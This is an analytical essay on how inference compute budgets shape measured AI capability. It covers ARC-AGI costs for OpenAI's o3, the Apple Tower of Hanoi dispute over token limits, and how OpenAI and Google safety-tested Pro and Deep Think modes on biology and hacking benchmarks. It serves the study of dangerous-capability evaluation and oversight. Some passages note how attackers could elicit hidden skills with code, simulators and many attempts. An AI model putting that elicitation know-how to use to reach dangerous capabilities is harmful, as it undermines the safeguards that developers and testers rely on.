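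OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, so a smaller budget may not explain the whole fall from 75.7% to 53%. OpenAI hadn't trained the released model directly on the puzzles, and had tuned it for chat and other products. It also said that customers couldn't get the level of inference compute used for the preview. The name "o3" therefore covered two sets of weights and several budgets, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed to the fall.

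### Ord's warning about logarithmic axes

In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, an essay published on the site of the research organisation Forethought in January 2025, Ord warned that the o1 and o3 charts overstate progress. Progress looks steady on them because the horizontal axis is logarithmic, which hides an exponential rise in compute. The familiar chart of Moore's law has a logarithmic vertical axis instead, so a straight line there understates progress.

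A straight line on such a chart has the form

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(C),

where C is compute and b is the gain in points per tenfold increase. Gaining ten more points therefore multiplies C by 10^(10/b). With the o1 chart's slope of about 30, ten points cost about 2.2 times the compute. With o3's slope of about five between its two settings, they would cost about 80 times the compute. The same straight line can describe a cheap improvement or a ruinous one.

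Brute force also typically needs exponentially more compute as accuracy rises. The curves from the 2024 experiment with repeated sampling are roughly straight between 20% and 80%, like o1's, so the o1 chart alone can't show that o1 does better than repeated sampling. Ord guessed that it does, but wanted developers to plot brute force and human performance on the same chart. He also noted that nobody had published results for o1 and o3 at the same cost. The high setting of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest setting of o1, so the jump from 32% to 88% within a few months reflected both a better model and much more compute.

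Ord thinks real progress would show up as a steeper line or a higher plateau. If the curve only shifts left, the same accuracy has become cheaper by a constant factor, which doesn't help for long if costs keep rising exponentially. AISI later found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, which is evidence of a steeper line.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that a rise in compute is not always a bad sign, because a model may use more tokens to do a bigger job, just as a person would need more hours. The important measure is the model's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. Gains can continue if that fraction stays constant as tasks grow, but if it rises, they will run out when the model becomes more expensive than the person.

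By this test, Ord was right about the o3 preview. ARC Prize paid people about $5 a puzzle, so the low setting cost five times as much as a person and the high setting about 900 times as much, for the same puzzles. Redwood Research's argument applies better to long software projects, where the size of the job grows.

### The price of a fixed score

Ord expected the cost to fall slowly. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and that compute itself becomes 1.4 times cheaper each year. Ord combined these estimates to get a fall in cost of about fourfold a year, or a factor of 1,000 in five years. His best guess was that AI systems would beat the preview's 88% at the same cost as a human in less than six years.

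They needed little more than a year:

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, low compute | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, high compute | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 87.5% | about $44 (presumed) |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

The November figures for Google's models come from a forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), and its price for Deep Think is an assumption. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported the last result in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, and ARC Prize verified the score. That result cost $0.52 per puzzle, about a tenth of what ARC Prize had paid a person. The o3 preview's high setting had cost nearly 9,000 times as much.

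Scores on ARC-AGI-1 can hardly rise further, so the newest results differ mainly in price. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the Anthropic model scored 97.5% at both high and maximum effort. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, maximum effort still raised its score from 88.3% to 90.4%. AnotherWrapper's *ARC-AGI*, a compilation of published scores that is less reliable than ARC Prize's own pages, lists Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 98.5% each, although Astra's tokens cost 13 times as much.

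Costs have probably fallen faster on ARC-AGI-1 than they generally do, because its public puzzles date from 2019 and developers can train on them, as OpenAI did for the o3 preview. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed capability level generally falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. For example, a score of about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, took OpenAI's o4-mini 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 about five million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

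Ord stresses that someone has to pay for inference at every use, but Epoch AI answers that the cost soon falls. If the fastest rate of decline holds, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Epoch AI says the rate might not hold, because small models that learn by imitating larger ones tend to be brittle, do especially well on benchmarks, and may have a minimum useful size. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* adds that a shortage of computing capacity could make the best models more expensive to use, even as cheaper ones quickly catch up with them.

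Both sides have a point, because their arguments concern different times. Ord's curve describes the cost of a new frontier result at release, when it may need a very large budget, while Epoch AI's trend describes what the same result will cost later, usually from another model.

### When an exceptional budget becomes the default

Default inference budgets have grown greatly. *OpenAI o1 results* reports that when ARC Prize ran o1-preview on the 400 public puzzles in September 2024, it took 70 hours, compared with 30 minutes for GPT-4o. In December 2024, the o3 preview's 56,000 tokens per attempt seemed large, but the programming model that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2026 uses about 60,000 for one ordinary answer. Two scores "at default settings" from 2024 and 2026 may therefore differ in budget by orders of magnitude, and ignoring this means attributing the whole difference in scores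 to the newer weights.

Under the realistic-budget definition, falling prices alone can make an old model more capable, but this would be slow for the o3 preview. If its price fell only because hardware became 1.4 times cheaper each year, the high setting would take about 20 years to fall from $4,560 to $5 a puzzle. Better software for running models would speed this up, but most of the fall in the price of an 88% score came from replacing the model.

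At the list price of $15 per million output tokens that AnotherWrapper gives for Gemini 3.1 Pro, $0.52 buys at most about 35,000 tokens. The o3 preview used 57 million per puzzle at its high setting, and a single attempt, at 56,000 tokens, used more than Gemini could have used in total. If the reported cost is right, training let a later model reach, in a fairly short run, performance for which OpenAI had needed more than a thousand parallel attempts.

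This weakens the idea that compute is simply a resource an operator can withhold. Withholding it from the o3 preview would have limited that model indefinitely, but the public would still have had access to equally good ARC-AGI-1 performance after about a year. The cost of a dangerous skill might not fall as fast as the cost of solving a well-known puzzle benchmark. Still, a safety tester who finds such a skill only at $4,560 a task has learned that later, cheaper models may have it too, and should test those models at their default settings as well.

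## The Tower of Hanoi dispute: inability or a token limit?

OpenAI's o1 and o3 scored higher when they had more compute, but more compute seemed to make no difference on some puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. The accuracy of reasoning models fell almost to zero once a puzzle passed a certain size, although the models mostly had plenty of their token budget left. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic weakness in how such models reason. Critics replied that some of the failures came from the experiment's own token limit. A larger budget would remove those failures if the critics were right; otherwise, the weakness lay in the weights.

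### Apple's experiment

The Tower of Hanoi, the best known of the four puzzles, has three pegs and n discs of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To free the largest disc, the player must first move the n − 1 smaller discs to the middle peg, and must later move them again to put them back on top. The shortest solution for n discs therefore takes twice as many moves as the shortest solution for n − 1 discs, plus one, or 2^n − 1 in total. The method stays the same, but each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the answer.

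The other puzzles were Checker Jumping, in which two rows of counters swap places; River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with a rival agent unless their own agent is there; and Blocks World, in which the player restacks blocks into a given order. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

Shojaee and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 alongside DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the reasoning training. They allowed these models up to 64,000 tokens per response and took 25 samples at each puzzle size. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini.

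Claude's reasoning mode solved the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs, and a little beyond that their accuracy was close to zero. They used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, until about the size where they began to fail, and then used fewer. Giving them the solution method in the prompt, so that they only had to follow it, didn't help. On the hardest puzzles, the models with and without reasoning both failed at every level of total compute that Shojaee and colleagues compared.

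### How many discs fit into 64,000 tokens

The most prominent reply came from Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, who credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of Lawsen's objections was that the answers to the larger puzzles would not fit within the limit. At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for n discs takes 10 × (2^n − 1) tokens:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
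|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

The list first exceeds 64,000 tokens at 13 discs. Other assumptions change this only slightly. At five tokens per move, 13 discs would fit and 14 would not. If a model writes the list once in its reasoning and again in its answer, 12 discs are already too many. Raising the limit doesn't help much either, because each doubling makes room for only one more disc. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the context window of Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview as 1,048,576 tokens, about 16 times Apple's limit. Even if the model could fill that window with moves, the largest puzzle it could write out would only go from 12 discs to 16.

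The limit therefore explains any failure at 13 discs or more, regardless of the model's ability to solve the puzzle. It can't directly explain failures at eight discs, where the list of moves takes up 4% of the budget. Lawsen first assumed that a model would rewrite the whole list after every move. Seven discs would then take 81,280 tokens, which would have matched the reported collapse. Lawsen corrected the calculation after readers pointed out that models don't do this.

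### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked models to write a Lua program that would print the solution for 15 discs, instead of listing the moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics. The program is short because the same method works for any number of discs.

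The result shows that the models could state the method, but it is weaker evidence that they could work it out themselves, since the program is a standard textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues make this point in a revised version of their paper, comparing a model that uses code to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration by hand. They wanted to test whether a model could carry out a long series of steps by itself.

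Someone who wants to know what a deployed model can do has less reason to exclude code, since many models can now run it. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that a frontier model solved 1% of problems with very long chains of steps without tools, and 88% when it could write and run code. All the runs without tools finished, so failed requests can't explain the gap. A tester who forbids code may therefore see almost no sign of a skill that the same model readily shows when it can run code.

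Apart from the token limit, Lawsen objected that Apple had marked models as failing at River Crossing puzzles that are impossible, since a boat for three allows no solution with six or more pairs. Apple's revised paper drops these cases but notes that most of the models had already collapsed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Solution length was a poor guide to difficulty when Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions. The model handled as many as 100 pairs with a boat for four, but struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

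### Failures before the limit

Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before they ran out of tokens, and suggests that they chose to stop early. In one informal replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". If early stopping were the main cause of the failures, the tests would have shown correct but unfinished lists of moves.

Shojaee and colleagues found illegal moves instead. With ten discs, the first typically came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. With eight discs, it came after about 40 of 255 moves, roughly 400 tokens into the list. *BeyondBench* (2025) contains a similar case from a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a seven-disc puzzle that takes 127 moves. The model made an illegal move at step 23, continued for another 40 steps, and then wrote that all the discs had reached the third peg.

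Two replications ruled out the token limit as the cause. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models under a 30,000-token limit. No run reached the limit, yet accuracy still collapsed within eight discs. The models did even worse when they could make one move at a time in a simulator that blocked illegal moves and showed them the new position, and they often returned to earlier positions. The study ran each test only once, so the exact sizes at which models failed are uncertain.

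Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so each answer was short. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight discs upward. It did worse when two copies took turns.

These results rule out the token limit as the main cause at eight discs, but they don't show that the models cannot reason. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a more modest explanation for failures on long, repetitive tasks such as adding large numbers, reversing lists and the Tower of Hanoi. At each step, the model has to pick out the few relevant tokens from a long and repetitive text. It does this slightly inaccurately, and the inaccuracies add up until one of them produces a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of likely ways to go wrong, q.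 When q is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²)),

where c is the length of the task. Suppose that r is such that a model solves the six-disc puzzle 95% of the time, and let c be the number of moves. The formula then gives 52% for seven discs, 17% for eight, 4% for nine and 1% for ten. The decline is smooth in the number of moves, but it looks like a sudden collapse on a chart with discs along the bottom, because each disc doubles the moves. These figures are invented, but they resemble Apple's result for DeepSeek-R1, which solved 18.2% of eight-disc puzzles and collapsed at nine. Raju and Netrapalli found close agreement on most of the eight tasks they tested with about 200,000 prompts, though the formula failed completely in one case.

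On this account, a higher token limit would not help, but more attempts might. If a model solved the ten-disc puzzle 1.1% of the time, all 25 samples in a test like Apple's would fail about three times in four. About 270 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success, which a simulator could easily identify. Nobody in the dispute reported trying this. Apple's near-zero scores are stronger evidence about single long answers than about what the same model would do with a large parallel budget and a verifier.

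### Telling an unfinished answer from a wrong one

Testers can often separate the two causes with a simple measurement, the truncation rate, which is the share of runs that stop because they reach the limit. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured it for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the 1,319 problems of the GSM8K test. The weights, prompts and scoring rule stayed the same, and only the limit changed:

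| Token limit | Accuracy | Truncation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

In a separate run on 512 of the problems, raising the token limit from 256 to 1,024 corrected 197 answers and made none wrong. Raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 on the full set changed seven answers, correcting none and making one wrong. Almost all the answers had already finished within 1,024 tokens, so the average length rose only from 290 tokens to 293.

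The truncation rate also gives an upper bound on what a higher limit can add. A run that finishes within the limit would normally finish the same way under a higher one, so only the cut-off runs can improve. With 0.2% of runs cut off at 1,024 tokens, a higher limit could add only about 0.2 points, and the remaining errors must have some other cause. In Su and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi test, the limit cut off no runs, so a higher limit could add nothing. The bound fails if a model shortens its answer because it expects to run out of room, which is what Lawsen suspected.

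Raising the token limit can also show how much of a gap between models is due to truncation. According to *CleanScore* (2026), increasing it from 320 to 768 tokens raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K problems from 71.0% to 93.0%, and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B's from 47.5% to 69.5%. Truncation fell to zero for both, so the token limit can't explain the remaining 23.5-point gap.

A high truncation rate doesn't prove that a model would have succeeded with more tokens. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that, under a 512-token limit, 99.0% of finished answers were right, compared with 31.8% of cut-off ones. We can't assume that the cut-off answers would also have reached 99% if finished, because easy questions tend to finish first, as they did when ARC Prize tested o3 at high effort.

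Some cut-off runs are stuck. Among 45,000 responses in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), only 31 reached the limit of 65,536 tokens, and 25 of those ended by repeating the same text exactly. The evidence in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) is less clear. On 50 problems from the MATH benchmark, a limit of 600 tokens cut off 58% of one model's answers, and a limit of 4,096 still cut off 22%. We can't tell from these runs whether the remaining 22% would have finished with a limit of 10,000 tokens or would never have finished.

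Cutting off a model's reasoning can make it score lower than it would with no reasoning at all. In *Broken Chains* (2026), a Gemini model answered 67% of AIME problems correctly without reasoning, but only 17% when it had to answer from truncated reasoning. A model that scores low at a tight limit may therefore score higher with an even smaller budget.

### Minimum token needs

A task's minimum token need is the smallest budget at which a given model reaches a chosen success rate. For the Tower of Hanoi, the budget must at least cover the full list of moves, however well the model is trained, unless the tester accepts a program instead. Most tasks have short answers, so models use nearly all their tokens on intermediate working.

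William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal explained why this working matters in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), a mathematical study of what transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can compute in principle. A transformer that has to answer at once passes its input through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, it therefore cannot do some simple step-by-step computations, such as simulating every machine with a fixed number of internal states. If the transformer can write tokens and read them back, they serve as its memory. It can then simulate any such machine using a number of tokens proportional to the input length. If the number of tokens can grow as a polynomial of the input length, such as its square or cube, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary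 computer can solve in polynomial time.

On this theory, cutting a run short takes away computation as well as space for the answer. A model with a strict token limit is computationally weaker than the same model without one, which supports treating capability as a function of budget. But the theorems prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Raju and Netrapalli use such results to define an ideal model that never makes mistakes, and they attribute real models' errors to small differences between the trained weights and the ideal ones.

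The number of tokens models need in tests doesn't follow the usual ranking of problems by difficulty. In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had five open models write up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning on 12 standard computing problems, then cut the reasoning off at various points and asked for an answer. To get half the answers right on lists of 80 numbers, one large model needed more tokens for sorting than for finding a subset that adds up to a target, even though sorting is far easier for computers. Wu and colleagues think sorting took more tokens because the model had to write out the whole sorted list and could make an error at every position.

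Training can also reduce the need for written reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates that frontier models can now do tasks that take people just over three minutes, with a 50% success rate and no written reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini, an earlier reasoning model, used about 1,500 reasoning tokens on tasks of that difficulty. The length of tasks that models can do without written reasoning has doubled about once a year, though this estimate has a wide margin of error.

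Because token needs vary between models, a token limit can reverse their ranking. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to reason briefly and compared them with commercial models at similar lengths. On the 2025 AIME, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 30% with an average of 1,945 tokens, while Google's far larger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 10% with 2,020. This comparison is useful to someone limited to 2,000 tokens per question, but it is weak evidence of which model is better at mathematics.

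### Competence and performance

Lawsen wanted tests that could "distinguish reasoning from typing". In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky drew a similar line between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the speaker's actual use of it, which also depends on memory, attention and slips of the tongue. English grammar allows the sentence "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", but few people can follow it. Linguists usually attribute this to overloaded memory rather than ignorance of the grammar.

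The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). He argued that a machine's failure, like a person's, may come from the test conditions rather than a lack of underlying ability. To compare the two fairly, researchers should give them similar constraints or adapt the task to each. A person who had to recite 255 moves without looking at the pegs would probably make a mistake too.

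On this view, a model that runs out of tokens at 13 discs has shown a limit of performance, and the Lua program is evidence of its competence. The illegal moves at eight discs are harder to classify. If they count as slips, almost any failure could, and no test could show that a model lacks competence. Linguists avoid this problem by looking for independent evidence. If listeners can follow the mouse sentence with pencil and paper, memory was probably the obstacle. The equivalent for a model is to remove the suspected constraint and rerun the test. Removing the token limit did not fix the failures at eight discs, but asking for a program produced correct solutions.

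Competence without reliable performance still matters for safety, because someone else can supply what is missing. A model that has learned a dangerous procedure but loses track after 40 steps may need only a code interpreter or a person checking each step to complete it.

### Succeeding if it tried

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin say that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Their definition distinguishes between failures that could receive the same score. A model that stops after 50 moves because the full list would be too long has not really tried, so its failure is poor evidence of inability, and the tester should improve the elicitation. A model that writes out a full eight-disc solution containing an illegal move has tried and failed. If it usually fails this way, it lacks the capability to list those moves unaided, although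 it may still be able to write a program that lists them.

A run that hits the limit is harder to judge because the answer depends on whether the limit counts as part of the circumstances. With a 64,000-token limit, the model can't write out the full list of moves for 13 discs. Without the limit, the same weights might succeed. Philosophers distinguish general from specific abilities in a similar way. A pianist in a room without a piano keeps the general ability to play but lacks the specific ability to play there. Apollo's distinction between absolute and contextual capabilities is much the same. But even a general ability has to be defined with some limit on the budget, because with an unlimited budget the random text generator would have the ability too.

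A safety tester can apply the account without settling that question. If many runs in a dangerous-capability test reach the limit, those runs were cut off, so the tester has to raise the limit before concluding that the model can't do the task. If every run finishes and fails, that is stronger evidence, but only about the kind of attempt the test allowed. The models Apple tested failed when they had to list the moves in a single unaided attempt, but an attacker could use code, a simulator and hundreds of attempts.

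## Pro and Deep Think modes: same weights, more compute

An attacker who wants many attempts at a question no longer has to organise them, because OpenAI and Google sell subscribers modes that do this automatically. OpenAI adds "Pro" to the ordinary model's name, and Google calls its mode Deep Think. In both, the model follows several lines of reasoning in parallel and returns one answer.

Developers report their safety tests in system cards or model cards. When a new mode runs on the weights of a model that already has a card, the developer has to decide whether the old results still apply. Relying on them assumes that the danger comes from the weights and that a larger compute budget changes it very little, while testing the mode separately treats the budget as something that could contribute to the danger. OpenAI and Google have each taken both approaches.

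### From o3-pro to GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025 without its own system card and referred users to the card for o3, because the underlying model was the same. Miles Brundage, who had earlier led policy research at OpenAI, objected that companies publish cards for whole systems because safety depends on more than the underlying model. If OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, he wanted the company to say so.

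OpenAI did say so two months later. In its GPT-5 system card, it called the results for GPT-5's reasoning version strong proxies for the Pro setting, and said it had therefore not repeated the tests with parallel compute. It did run its biological tests on Pro as well, because GPT-5 was already near the High threshold in biology and OpenAI knew that parallel compute could raise some scores. High is the level at which OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls for strong safeguards.

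The logic of this exception is easy to write down. Let b be the ordinary model's score on a test, g the gain from the high-compute mode, and T the score that would change the developer's decision. The ordinary model's result leads to the wrong decision only if

b < T ≤ b + g.

A model far below T needs a separate test only if g is large, and a model above T doesn't need one because it already has its safeguards. But nobody knows g without running the high-compute mode on a similar model.

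OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) without publishing separate safety results for them. The card released with GPT-5.4 covered only the ordinary reasoning version, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Two AI safety researchers criticised this. They had been testing a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which mistakenly ran GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology research skills. The mistake cost about $6,000, and Pro did considerably better than they had expected. On questions about scientific figures, Pro scored around 78% without tools, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 with tools, though Pro had come out eight weeks earlier. When the researchers looked for safety results to compare with their own, they found none.

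Reading figures takes much less skill than making a weapon, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5.2 Pro was dangerous. The critics thought it highly unlikely that even GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, mainly because OpenAI's products include filters for dangerous biological requests. They objected to the missing information because, without test results for the strongest system on sale, outsiders can't tell how quickly risky skills are improving.

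The critics at first wondered whether Pro was a separate model. They corrected their post after readers pointed them to what OpenAI had written about o3-pro and GPT-5. But they kept their main recommendation, that a team of one to three people should test new models independently after release. They expected cost to be the main obstacle, and the fact that they accidentally spent $6,000 on a single benchmark suggests they were right.

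### What OpenAI tested on GPT-5.5 Pro

In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) kept the phrase "strong proxies" but added a rule. OpenAI now tests Pro separately when it judges that the setting could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed. It discusses Pro's results on three tests:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how for producing biological weapons (multiple choice) | below 80% | 81.67% | 80% for experts |
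| Biochemistry | 32.32% | 39.26% | 30.97% for GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| CVE-Bench (finding and exploiting flaws in web applications) | slightly above earlier models | slightly above earlier models | |

The know-how test is an example of b < T ≤ b + g. GPT-5.5 scored below the experts and Pro scored just above them, so anyone who relied on the ordinary model's result would have wrongly concluded that Pro was below the experts too. The margin is less than two points, though, and the scores may not be directly comparable. OpenAI scores this test in two ways, depending on whether a refusal counts as a success, and doesn't say which it used for Pro.

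OpenAI had decided in advance that a 30% jump in biochemistry between models would call for further investigation. It measures the jump in percentage points, so Pro's gain of 8.29 over GPT-5.4 Thinking is well below the threshold. As a proportion of the older model's score, the gain is 27%, which is much closer. The new weights added only 1.35 points and running them in Pro mode added the other 6.94, so a reader who saw only the ordinary model's score would conclude that biochemical skill had hardly changed.

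These results didn't change OpenAI's classification, because it already treated GPT-5.5 as High in both biology and hacking and applied the safeguards for that level. OpenAI doesn't discuss Pro in its assessment of AI self-improvement, where it judged that GPT-5.5 had no plausible chance of reaching High. Leaving Pro out is defensible if the ordinary model is far enough below the threshold, but OpenAI published no estimate of g for this kind of work.

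OpenAI had less need to test Pro separately for hacking, because its ordinary hacking tests already allow many attempts. In its capture-the-flag exercises, the model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 16 times on each exercise and reported the success rate for 12 attempts. It didn't run these exercises on Pro because GPT-5.5 had already saturated them. In a separate set of tests on simulated networks, the model passed if it succeeded in at least one of 16 trials. These are best-of-n scores with a perfect verifier, since the string is either correct or not.

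OpenAI also tested whether GPT-5.5 had reached Critical, the level above High. It ran the model in high-compute set-ups that could pursue many lines of investigation for days, targeting web browsers and other well-defended software. GPT-5.5 found credible flaws but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI attributes this to the model's poor judgement about which leads to pursue, and says breadth of search was not the main bottleneck. If so, more parallel runs would have helped little. OpenAI acknowledges that longer runs or different software around the model might bring out more capability than its tests did.

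### Google's separate card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google, by contrast, initially gave Deep Think its own safety assessment. When it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025, it published a 20-page model card for that mode alone. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the company ran its full set of safety tests because of "exceptional differences" from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deep Think scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, for example, compared with 21.6% for Pro.

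Google added safeguards to Deep Think before release because, after testing, it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a critical capability level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's policy defines critical capability levels as those at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards, and sets lower alert thresholds as early warnings. Deep Think reached the alert threshold. Eight internal and seven external experts tried to get useful help from it for an attack, and estimated that it gave substantially more help with some parts of the process than searching the web.

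This is good evidence for testing high-compute products, but weaker evidence about the effect of compute. Google had given Deep Think extra reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, so it differed from Gemini 2.5 Pro in more than its compute budget. The tested version of Deep Think also differed slightly from the one customers received, with a different prompt and set-up for handling long answers. Google DeepMind didn't think these differences affected its assessment. But if capability depends on budget, testers would want to keep the handling of long answers the same.

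Outside testing of such modes has been scarce. Epoch AI described *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* as the most comprehensive independent evaluation of a high-compute setting it knew of. Google commissioned the evaluation, which covered mathematics.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the missing card

For the next generation, Google treated Deep Think as part of the ordinary model. It announced the mode with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. According to *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, safety testers got access before subscribers, who received it on 4 December. In *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, Doshi (2025) credits the mode's scores to parallel reasoning, which lets it explore several hypotheses at once.

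Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) calls Deep Think an "optional setting". The card has two sentences on the mode's safety, one about content safety and the other about severe risks. Both report results consistent with the assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, without separate figures. The card is dated November, but Google DeepMind updates its cards, so it may have added these sentences later.

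In February 2026, Google released a major upgrade of Deep Think to subscribers. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* also offered access through its programming interface, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, reports was for selected researchers, engineers and companies. The new scores were far higher, especially on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the grid puzzles that ARC Prize had used to test o3:

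| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45.1% |
| February 2026 | Upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |

At release, Google published its benchmark methods in *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* but no safety results. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought it would be "nuts" to skip the model card after such a jump in capability. He also worried that companies that publish their risks attract scrutiny, while those that publish nothing avoid it. Mowshowitz reports that Google had to correct its first statement, then said its safety policy didn't require new tests for the upgrade, although it had run some and would share the results soon. Mowshowitz welcomed the tests but called it unacceptable to delay the results and to claim the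 tests were optional.

Google's policy is to test models at fixed intervals and whenever it detects a significant jump in capability. In August 2025 it counted Deep Think's improvement as such a jump. Google reported that the February upgrade scored 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, a slightly smaller gain than the one in August. But the gain on ARC-AGI-2 was more than 50 points, so the reported position is hard to reconcile with Google's earlier one, unless a jump from extra compute doesn't count.

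Much of this jump came from new weights rather than extra compute. SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model for advanced reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro launched on 19 February, shortly after the upgrade. Mowshowitz then learned that the upgraded Deep Think had already been running on that model, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* confirms that the current version is based on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 53.5 points between Gemini 3 Pro and the upgraded Deep Think, the new weights account for 46 without any special mode, and Deep Think adds the other 7.5. For a short time, then, Google's subscribers were using a new model that had no model card and was presented as a high-compute mode of the old one.

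The gains also varied widely by task. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering* reports that the upgraded Deep Think has a competitive programming rating of 3,455, compared with 2,512 for Gemini 3 Pro, but scores only 81.5% on questions that combine text and images, compared with 81.0%. An estimate of g from one kind of task may therefore be badly wrong for another.

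### The tests Google published with Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google DeepMind included the missing results in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which describes a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode" and concludes that the model reached none of the critical capability levels.

Hacking is the only area for which the card compares the model with and without Deep Think. After allowing for the cost of inference, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think. Even with a great deal of compute, the results didn't suggest higher capability. One likely reason is the way Google tests hacking. In the 2.5 Deep Think evaluations, a challenge counted as solved if any of up to 50 attempts succeeded. If Google kept that method, the ordinary model already had many attempts and a perfect verifier, so Deep Think's parallel reasoning could add little.

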